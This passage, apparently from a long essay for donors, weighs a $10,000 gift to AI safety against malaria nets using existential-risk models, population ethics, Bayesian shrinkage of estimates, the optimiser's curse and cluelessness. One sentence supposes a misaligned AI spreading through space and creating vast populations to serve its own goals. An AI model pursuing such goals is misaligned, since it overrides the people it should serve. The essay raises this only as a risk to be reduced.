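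Reducing the risk by one in four billion for $10,000 is equivalent to $4 billion per basis point. But the published cost estimates mostly leave out the chances of replacement and harm, which together cut the gift's effect to a fifth, so AI safety beats nets only if the published cost is below $800 million per basis point. Both versions of Hazem's doubling model are below this threshold, at $12 million and $420 million. Most of Linch's range and most of NunoSempere's are also below it, but they extend up to $1 billion and $1.25 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of $10 billion is far above it.

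Counting lives slightly overstates the value of the AI safety gift compared with nets. Nets mostly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, who would have fewer years left by the time it happened. The economist Charles Jones assumes that a 40-year-old with 40 years to live would lose 30 of them in a catastrophe ten years away. A similar adjustment would cut the 16 lives to 12.

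### Jones's model of national spending

Jones also leaves out future generations in his main calculation, but he asks how much a whole country should spend. In his model, people give up some consumption for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of them. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%, and another year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained.

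If a life is valued at $10 million, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He has no data on how well the spending would work, so across these runs he varied the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from zero to 99%.

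The recommended amounts seem too high on Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. If the full cost is included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the baseline case justifies no spending. The first dollar would be worth spending if the risk were 5%.

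His assumption about effectiveness is also far more pessimistic than the others. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so the first $10,000 would remove a risk of only about 1 in 800 billion. Even if no other funder would have paid and the work could do no harm, that would save 0.01 lives, about 1/200 as many as the nets save. But Jones chose the figure to describe an enormous national programme, so it isn't a good estimate of what a small research group achieves. In his model, the first dollar does only 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar in the first $29 trillion, so the model can't include a few unusually cheap projects at the start.

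### Counting future people

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might otherwise have lived later. Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of how many people that is:

- *100 trillion (10¹⁴)*: humanity stays on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century, and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species.
- *A billion billion (10¹⁸)*: there is a one-in-a-billion chance that people spread through the solar system, which could support 10²⁷ lives before the Sun changes too much.
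- *A trillion trillion (10²⁴)*: Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least this high. Settling the Milky Way could allow 10³⁶ lives, or 10⁴⁵ if the inhabitants were digital minds, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of the smaller number is enough to reach 10²⁴.

The two larger estimates depend on futures that probably won't happen, because the largest scenario dominates an average. Suppose a donor gives a 99% chance to a future with 10¹⁴ people and a 1% chance to one with a trillion people per century for 100 million years, or 10¹⁸ in all. The average is about 10¹⁶, and 99% of it comes from the unlikely scenario. Pessimism has a much weaker effect, since a 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the average.

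Greaves and MacAskill include the smallest estimate partly so that their case doesn't rest on such scenarios. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the $10,000 gift saves 200,000 of them in expectation. On their own cautious figures, $100 would then save 100 lives in expectation if spent on AI safety, compared with 0.025 for nets and 0.02 for preparing for pandemics. AI safety therefore saves far more lives per dollar than nets even on the smallest estimate, but pandemic work saves more than nets only on the larger ones.

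### If every century is equally dangerous

Multiplying the fall in risk by 10¹⁴ lives assumes that humanity, if it survives this danger, will last its full million years. But later dangers could wipe it out soon afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the implications in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*.

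Let *V* be the expected value of the future as seen from today. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again, so:

***V* = (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *V*)**

Solving this gives *v* + *V* = *v* ÷ *r*, which is what surviving the present century is worth. Now suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so:

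**gain = *f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v***

Removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth exactly one century, whether that risk is 20% or 1%, because the size of the risk cancels out. At 20%, removing the risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. At 1%, the chance rises by only one percentage point, but survival is worth 100 centuries.

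If the risk is 5% in every century, the gift removes one 25-millionth of this century's risk. A century has 10 billion lives, so the gift saves 400 lives instead of 200,000. That is still far more than the nets save, but at Greaves and MacAskill's cautious price the gift would save only four.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that make the future more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far away it is, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of one century when the risk is 20%. In these models, a higher constant risk never makes work on existential risk more valuable and often makes it less so, although people who think humanity is in great danger usually take that danger as a reason to do the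 work.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that several well-known estimates are too high for related reasons.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over a very long time. Nick Bostrom imagines a population of a billion lasting a billion years on Earth, or 10¹⁶ lives in all, and calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives. This is correct if the cut applies to the total risk. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Nobody today can control the risk a million years from now, so even a tiny cut in the total risk may be impossible to achieve.

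The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that removing 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes for $250 billion would cost between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved, using the highest of their three estimates of that risk. Thorstad recalculates this assuming a 20% total risk in each century, most of which the spending doesn't affect, and the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

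The third is to assume that the population will be as large as resources allow. Birth rates in most developed countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, and many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking before 2100. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

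This is a good reason not to assume that a planet will be full just because it could be, but it is weaker evidence about the very distant future. Mathers (2025) asked for replies to Thorstad in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, and Ryan Greenblatt answered that low birth rates are unstable, since groups that have more children will eventually make up more of the population. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group opposes it. Thorstad doubts the first point, because birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and children often don't share their parents' wish for large families. He accepts that digital minds could change the picture.

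The table shows what the gift saves on each assumption if it lowers the risk by two in a billion.

| Whose lives are at stake | Number of lives | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 16 |
| Everyone still to be born if birth rates stay low | 30 billion | 60 |
| 10 billion per century, with a 20% risk in each | 50 billion | 100 |
| 10 billion per century, with a 1% risk in each | 1 trillion | 2,000 |
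| 10 billion per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 200,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate | 10¹⁸ | 2 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate | 10²⁴ | 2 million billion |

AI safety comes out ahead of nets in every row, so a donor who accepts the two-in-a-billion figure doesn't have to assume an enormous future to prefer it. The size of the future matters more to a donor who thinks the gift reduces risk by much less than that.

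### A dangerous period that ends

The usual reply to the constant-risk model is that the present is especially dangerous. On this view, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be much safer if it survives this "time of perils".

Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries and the future after that is worth *S*. Preventing a catastrophe this century leads to the safe period only if humanity also survives the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, so most of the gain is:

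***f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S***

With a 20% risk in each dangerous century, removing a tenth of this century's risk has the following value, in centuries like ours:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The danger must therefore end soon, and the risk must then become very low. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

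Thorstad finds the arguments for such a steep fall unconvincing. One argument is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20. Another argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, although the worst risks come from new technology, and it assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way.

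He leaves aside the argument that matters most to this donor, which is that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If so, success in AI safety might prevent one catastrophe and also make later ones less likely. The constant-risk model would then greatly understate the value of that success. But this requires AI that is both safe and powerful enough to protect civilisation for a very long time, which is much more to achieve than avoiding a disaster this century.

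Richard Chappell argues, in a passage quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The table supports him. A 1% chance of the best case, worth 160 centuries, raises the average value from 0.1 centuries to 1.7 if the risk otherwise stays constant. As with the population estimates, nearly all of the average comes from an unlikely scenario.

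Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, extends the model by using years instead of centuries and varying how long the action's effect lasts. One set of results assumes that an action removes one part in 10,000 of the annual risk for five years. With constant risk and value, this is worth about four hours of the world as it is today. If there is a time of perils, it is worth about three days. If the value of each year also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space, it is worth 55,000 years. Adding a second dangerous period later on lowers these values by less than a fifth, so they depend far more on how the value of the future grows than on whether danger returns once.

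In most of these cases, the value is about ten times higher if the effect lasts 50 years instead of five. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might eventually have taken a similar step.

### Later events that cancel the effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks how quickly the effect of an action fades. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a small amount, *p*. For the second option, he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

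Those benefits last until some later event cancels them. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the work had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. In both cases, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If there are *c* such events per year on average, the benefits last 1 ÷ *c* years on average. Civilisation on Earth provides about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, so if people never leave:

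**expected benefit ≈ *p* × 6 billion ÷ *c***

Tarsney chooses a very low value for *p*. He assumes that if everyone on Earth spent all their working hours on survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is two in 100 trillion. Work on existential risk then does more good than public health only if cancelling events happen less than about once every 80 million years. If people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the benefits keep growing, and the threshold becomes once every 7,400 years. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each planet before moving on, and at that slower pace the events would have to be nearly ten times rarer for existential risk work to do more good.

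These results depend on *p* as much as on assumptions about the distant future. At the rate in the running example, $1 million lowers the near-term risk by two in 10 million. If civilisation then has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the rest of the thousand years, *p* is two in 100 million, a million times Tarsney's figure. Work on existential risk would then have the higher expected value even if people stayed on Earth and a cancelling event happened every 100 years.

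Tarsney also calculates the result for a donor who is uncertain. A one-in-1,000 chance that people settle the stars, combined with a one-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events then happen only once in a million years, makes the work on existential risk 47 times as good as public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of huge digital populations makes it about 160 billion times as good, but nearly all of that figure depends on assumptions whose combined probability is one in a trillion. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up against his challenge if one simply maximises expected value, but that it may rely on probabilities too small for many people to be willing to act on.

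### When risk and value are linked

In Forethought's example of well-run and badly run worlds, the more dangerous world had the worse future. Thorstad points out that a dangerous world probably has a shorter future too, so a donor shouldn't estimate the fall in risk and the size of the future separately and then multiply them.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, and the gift removes one part in 50 million of this century's risk in either case. In the dangerous world, the gift lowers the risk by four in a billion, and survival is worth 50 billion lives. In the safe world, it lowers the risk by two in 100 billion, and survival is worth 10 trillion lives. The gift therefore saves an expected 200 lives in either world. A donor who multiplied the average fall in risk by the average size of the future would get about 10,000, which is 50 times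 too high.

The correction could also go the other way. If the dangerous world is one where AI is the only serious threat, a gift that averts it may lead to an especially long future. The donor needs to estimate how long humanity would last in the cases where the gift prevents a catastrophe.

### Whether it matters that future people exist

All the larger estimates depend on the assumption that it is good to bring happy people into existence, which many people reject. On the view philosophers call neutrality, it is good to make people happy, but creating more happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but those who would have lived later would lose nothing, because they would never exist. The estimate for the gift would then return to roughly 16 lives.

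The view is attractive because the prospect of happy children doesn't seem to give anyone a duty to have them. But it is hard to state consistently. On this view, adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, whether that person's life would be decent or wonderful. The two additions then seem equally good, although the wonderful life is plainly better. Defenders can reply that "neither better nor worse" doesn't mean "exactly as good", but they must then explain how to compare acts that affect how many people will live.

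Neutrality also reduces the stakes less if the catastrophe is something other than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which a misaligned AI or a dictator spreads through space and creates enormous populations to serve its goals. Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think creating miserable ones is bad, so they have a reason to prevent such a future even if they would not pay to create a good one.

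Some donors are unsure which view is right and average across them. If a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that future lives count fully, and uses the smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ people, those lives add 2,000 to the 16. Tarsney notes that this averaging lets views that count future people dominate the decision even when the donor thinks those views are probably false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral views share a common scale that would make such an average meaningful.

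## Correcting estimates that rest on weak evidence

All the estimates for the AI safety gift come from multiplying uncertain numbers, so a donor has to decide how much to trust the result. In a famous calculation of this kind, presented at the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference, the institute's Anna Salamon estimated that funding work on AI risk would save about eight lives per dollar.

Salamon assumed a 7% chance that AI would destroy humanity, with about 7 billion lives at stake, for an expected loss of 490 million lives. A dollar would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 875 million to save eight of those lives. At that rate, $61 million would have eliminated the whole risk, and $10,000 would save 80,000 lives, 5,000 times the running estimate of 16.

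She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes seemed high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust and would be only about ten times worse if powerful AI arrived more gradually.

The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that covered the conference live, called Salamon's figures "especially silly". Readers later discussed them in the comments on a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011). One thought any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, said he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director, later said the estimate was not robust. Salamon agreed, and said her estimate of a donation's impact had fallen but was still high.

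### Combining an estimate with a prior

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained what is wrong with taking such figures at face value. If a new restaurant has three reviews averaging five stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would expect the older one to be better, because three reviews are little evidence.

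BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusts for ratings based on few reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

The imaginary reviews represent a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence about a particular case. For a donation, the prior is a belief about how much good charities usually do. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the corrected value is a weighted average:

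**corrected value = (prior mean ÷ prior spread² + estimate ÷ error²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior spread² + 1 ÷ error²)**

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. "Spread" and "error" are both standard deviations. Karnofsky's examples use a prior with a mean of 0, which represents an average charity rather than a useless one, and a spread of 1. The formula then simplifies to the estimate divided by (1 + error²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001.

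A larger claim can therefore deserve less weight than a smaller one. If the error is always as large as the estimate, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 after the correction, a hundred times as much as a claim of 1,000. This is Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging, since the mugger gains nothing by promising more. He can still win with a large enough promise if we only assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, as people often do to be cautious, because its expected value is then still 0.01% of whatever he promises.

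Karnofsky doubted that donors could usually do this calculation, because they can't write down a reliable prior. He used the formula to defend a habit of giving more weight to well-supported estimates. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) illustrates this with two bets that each pay $100 if won. One depends on a fair coin and the other on whether an unfamiliar business will sell shares to the public, which the investor guesses is 50% likely. Both have an expected value of $50. If the investor has won only a third of their past bets, that is a reason to doubt the second estimate but hardly affects the first.

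### The shape of the prior

Charities differ so much in effectiveness that it is often more natural to compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The same formula then applies to the exponents. Suppose the prior is centred on 1 with a spread of one order of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of charities fall between 0.1 and 10. An estimate of 1,000, or 10³, with an error of two orders of magnitude gets a fifth of the weight. The exponent therefore falls from 3 to 0.6, which gives a corrected estimate of 10^0.6, or about 4. With the bell-curve prior, an estimate of 1,000 fell to 0.001.

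The 4 is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The expected value, or average, is about 33, because a small chance of a very large value pulls it up. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that someone maximising expected value needs the average. Karnofsky's 2014 article uses medians because he thinks distributions like this produce unrealistically high averages. Even if the donor uses averages, the estimate of 1,000 raises the charity's expected value by a factor of only 2.3, because a charity about which the donor knows nothing already has an expected value of 14 under this prior.

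In the running example, the uncorrected estimate for the AI safety gift is 16 lives. To correct it, suppose a typical charity saves 0.02 lives per $10,000, a hundredth of what the nets save, and the prior again has a spread of one order of magnitude.

| Error in the estimate of 16 lives | Median after correction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| One order of magnitude | 0.6 | 2.1 |
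| Two orders of magnitude | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The estimate of two lives for the nets falls only to about 1.9 if it has an error of 0.15 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.4). If the estimate for the gift to AI safety has an error of one order of magnitude, it becomes 2.1 lives, so the gift is about as good as the nets. But the prior is also a guess, and widening its spread to one and a half orders of magnitude raises the 2.1 to 13.

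Applying the whole correction to the 16 lives probably goes too far. If the people who made an estimate already allowed for the rarity of very effective charities, correcting it again counts the same doubt twice. The reply to Karnofsky quotes a commenter, Oscar Cunningham, who says donors should adjust an estimate only as far as their priors differ from those behind it. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* similarly rejects a further penalty on the final result because GiveWell has already been sceptical in setting its inputs.

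The estimate of 16 lives already includes discounts for replacement and harm, and the cost of a basis point comes partly from people's overall judgements. A reasonable estimate for a donor who counts only people alive today is therefore between two and 16 lives. At the lower end, AI safety has almost no advantage over the nets.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best-looking option creates a similar problem. Suppose a donor compares ten projects that would each save two lives, using estimates that are typically ten times too high or too low. The best-looking project will typically appear to save about 70 lives. With 100 projects, the best-looking one will typically appear to save more than 600. This can happen even if no individual estimate is biased, because the donor tends to choose a project whose estimate is far too high.

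Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimiser's curse. It is a particular problem when some options have good evidence behind them and others have almost none, because the poorly understood ones are more likely to look spectacular by mistake. People who give to AI safety have often chosen it from a long list of causes because its expected value looked highest.

Even global health, where the evidence is much better, has a history of optimistic estimates. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer claimed that $200 could save a life. GiveWell later estimated that saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation cost up to $1,600, and its recent figure is $5,500. Inflation may explain part of the rise, but Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more closely GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it usually found.

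Smith and Winkler recommend correcting every estimate towards a suitable prior, which removes the curse. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst doubts that donors can do this. An organisation with a long record of predictions and measured results could use it to work out a prior, but nobody has such a record for preventing existential catastrophes. Without one, the analyst argues, the correction replaces a hard problem with another that is just as hard. The analyst recommends favouring projects that look good under several different models, and funding some work with observable results. Karnofsky also relied on judgement and several lines of evidence, so the two disagree more about whether to call this approach Bayesian than about what donors should do.

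### Whether the prior is too sceptical

The reply to Karnofsky accepts that priors matter but argues that his examples are far too extreme. In his bell-curve model, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average itself, so almost no realistic amount of evidence could overcome the prior.

To see how much doubt is needed, the reply assumes that an estimate is either right or worthless. It compares Salamon's estimate for AI risk research, eight lives saved per dollar, with global health charities that save a life for $1,000. On these figures, AI risk research does more good per dollar unless the chance that the estimate is right is below about 1 in 10,000. The reply argues that nobody has grounds to be that sure the estimate is wrong.

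The argument is much weaker with the figures in the running example. The AI safety gift is estimated to save 16 lives and the nets two, so a donor should prefer the nets if the estimate of 16 has less than a one in eight chance of being right. Ordinary doubt could justify a chance that low. If the donor also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the estimate for the gift rises from 16 lives to 200,000, and the chance would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

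For donors who give moral weight to future people, the reply offers a thought experiment about a coin that always lands heads if humanity could have a vast future and can prevent its loss, and is fair otherwise. Someone who would be convinced by 40 heads in a row can't have started with a probability much below one in a trillion. This shows that most people's priors are less extreme than the one in Karnofsky's model, but not that they are high enough to justify a donation.

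Past successes are another test of a prior. Eradicating smallpox cost about $400 million and has saved more than 100 million lives, or at least 2,500 for each $10,000 spent. Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, argued that Karnofsky's example priors would have more or less ruled out such a success in advance. He has since explained that he meant the example priors were narrower than Karnofsky's own beliefs, not that GiveWell would have refused to fund the eradication.

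Shulman is clearly right about the bell curve. Under the running example's prior, which works in orders of magnitude, about one charity in six million would do as well as smallpox eradication. That seems low but not absurd, considering how many charitable projects people have tried. Shulman's stronger objection is that even this kind of prior nearly rules out a long future for humanity before anyone has looked at the evidence. If humanity can last for millions of years, some ways of preventing its extinction must do enormous good per dollar, and the prior makes charities that effective almost impossible.

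Shulman prefers a prior with a "fatter tail", which gives extreme successes a higher probability. Karnofsky thinks the important question is whether the chance of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. In an example from the reply, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second impact is 100 times larger but 1,000 times rarer, so a donor needs good evidence to believe that a charity achieves it. According to the reply, such evidence is often easy to get. Just knowing what a charity is trying to do rules out most of the million. Similarly, a traveller who meets a friend abroad soon recognises them, even though the meeting was extremely unlikely.

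Sceptics can also choose numbers that are too small. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that nobody can tell whether $1,000 for AI safety lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex, that the second figure is absurd. He imagined a researcher who has won the lottery twice and is about to start a dangerous AI when a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb strike. He calculated that the probability of all this was about 10⁻⁶⁵.

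This is a good warning against lowering a probability estimate just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. But a gift's net effect can be tiny or zero even if neither its chance of helping nor its chance of harming is small. Alexander's story shows that it would be strange for a gift to have only a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping, but not that its net effect must be much larger than that.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

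Karnofsky applied his scepticism to the Singularity Institute. When GiveWell published *Singularity Summit* (2010), people had asked him several times for his opinion of the institute, but he knew its work mainly from blogs and a conversation with its president. In 2012 he published a long critique, arguing that an AI designed to pursue a supposedly "friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected a safer possibility, a "tool" that would give people information and leave them to act on it. He also found the institute's arguments vague and doubted its competence.

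Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, agreed that it had been badly organised and said he was already fixing this. He also agreed that many of its arguments were unclear, and explained that writing them all out would take more time and money than it had. But he thought that if friendly AI was hard to build, not trying would be even worse. He argued that tools would have hidden dangers too, and that making them safe would require the same expertise as making agents safe.

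The two still disagreed in January 2014, when Muehlhauser complained in Open Philanthropy's *conversation on existential risk* (2014) that Karnofsky was investigating catastrophes that hardly mattered if most of the value was in the long-run future. But by 2016 Karnofsky had publicly changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and the following year Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Muehlhauser went to work at Open Philanthropy.

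This change of mind does not show that Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar was right, since someone can think that AI is a serious danger and still doubt that $61 million would have removed it. It is also compatible with Karnofsky's formula, which gives an estimate more weight as further investigation reduces its error. But scepticism has a downside, because a donor who followed his 2012 conclusions would have avoided the field when it had very little money and an extra $10,000 might have achieved much more than it does now.

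### Checks a donor can run

A donor can test an estimate without settling on a prior. One useful check is to replace each input with a range, then vary one input at a time while keeping the others at their usual values. For the AI safety gift, which saves 16 lives with the usual values, the results are:

| Input | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the money pays for extra work and the effect is good | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 12 million | 0.2 to 133 |
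| Chance that the money changes what is done | 30% | 90% | 10 to 29 |
| Chance that an effect is good | 55% | 90% | 4 to 32 |
| Size of a harm relative to a benefit | 2 times | 0.3 times | 4 to 24 |

The amount of risk removed matters most, since it changes the answer by a factor of more than 800, but it is also the hardest input to improve. A donor with a few hours might learn more by asking the organisation what it would do with another $10,000 and its critics how that work could backfire.

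Combining the extreme values gives outer limits for the whole estimate. A physics course at the University of Illinois teaches students to find the upper limit by choosing the values that make the answer largest, and the lower limit by choosing those that make it smallest. For this gift, the limits are 520 lives saved and 210 lives lost. The worst case combines a high chance of harm with the *largest* effect on risk, because a larger effect makes a gift that does more harm than good even worse. Such combinations are unlikely, but the negative limit shows that the donor can't rule out harm by using a cautious estimate of the effect's size.

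Another check is to calculate the estimate a different way. The estimate of 16 lives is based on a price of $100 million per basis point, before any discount for harm. At that price, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would lower the risk by almost 0.2 percentage points. A donor who finds this too optimistic for one year's work should use a higher price.

Agreement between methods is much more convincing if they don't rely on the same guesses. Suppose four independent estimates, each with an error of one order of magnitude, all give 16 lives. Their combined error is half an order of magnitude, and the corrected value rises from 2.1 lives for a single estimate to 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of one half, it rises only to 3.4. Published estimates of the cost of reducing risk often rely on the same opinions, so a donor should not treat them as independent.

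It also helps to redo the arithmetic. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* estimates the value of funding research papers that persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. It assumes a 10% risk from AI, and that 100 good papers costing $100,000 each would persuade 30% of researchers. The post's author gets "a little over two" lives saved per dollar and is immediately suspicious of such a high number, but the stated inputs and a population of 7 billion give 21 lives per dollar.

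The suspicion was justified, because the calculation assumes that nobody else would have paid for the papers, that the persuaded researchers would know how to make AI safe, and that their employers would let them. If each of these assumptions had a one-in-five chance of being true, given the ones before it, the estimate would fall from 21 lives per dollar to 0.17.

An estimate that leaves out a step can also be wrong about whether a gift helps at all. After Salamon's talk, one listener tried a similar calculation in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, with a 20% chance that powerful AI would arrive quickly through a simple design and a 60% chance that it would develop slowly and messily. The two possibilities were about equally important but called for different actions. Work that prepared for the simple design and discouraged research on messy systems could make the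 slow path more dangerous. A calculation that considered only the simple design would have counted the benefit of this work but missed the harm.

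## When no single probability is justified

The corrections so far treat the estimate of 16 lives as a noisy measurement whose error the donor can roughly judge. But someone asked for the probability that an AI treaty will still be in force in 300 years might say 5% or 50%, and no evidence clearly favours either figure. Philosophers call this deep uncertainty. Shrinking such an estimate towards a prior doesn't help much, because the donor would have to make up the size of the error too.

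When deep uncertainty is most severe, a donor is clueless, meaning they have no justified view on whether a gift's total long-run effects would be better or worse than those of the alternative.

### Effects nobody can foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that everyone who judges actions by their consequences is in this position. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the worry with Johann Kühberger, a priest who reportedly said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

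Much smaller acts also have large effects. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects which children some of them later conceive, and therefore everything those children and their descendants do. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total is typically around 100 units good or bad.

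These unpredictable effects cancel in expectation, however. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them when comparing the two choices. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Greaves's reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. If you know only that a book has a cover of a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves answers that the principle only needs limits, and that the two stories about the dictator are a clear case where it works.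 *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between these easy cases and harder ones.

### Specific reasons on both sides

The harder cases involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are specific reasons to think that one option would tend to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

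Malaria nets are her main example. Saving children may increase the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Mogensen cites studies in which the fall in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it doesn't. A larger population could damage the environment or lead to more inventions. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume that they cancel. The same is true of AI safety research, which might prevent a catastrophe or help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

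Greaves points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also fits this description, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She suggests that donors may be worrying too much, or that her three conditions may not fully explain their worry. One difference is that people usually find out whether a job suits them, while a donor to AI safety never finds out whether the gift helped.

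### A set of probabilities

A donor can keep the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. Suppose the donor thinks the $10,000 gift has a 4-in-10-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, but could justify any figure from 1 to 5 in 10 billion for its chance of causing one. Each probability in the set then gives a different net effect, from raising the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion to lowering it by 3 in 10 billion.

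| Net fall in risk | Lives saved, counting people alive today | Lives saved, counting 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 billion | 2.4 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 10,000 |
| Minus 1 in 10 billion | −0.8 | −10,000 |

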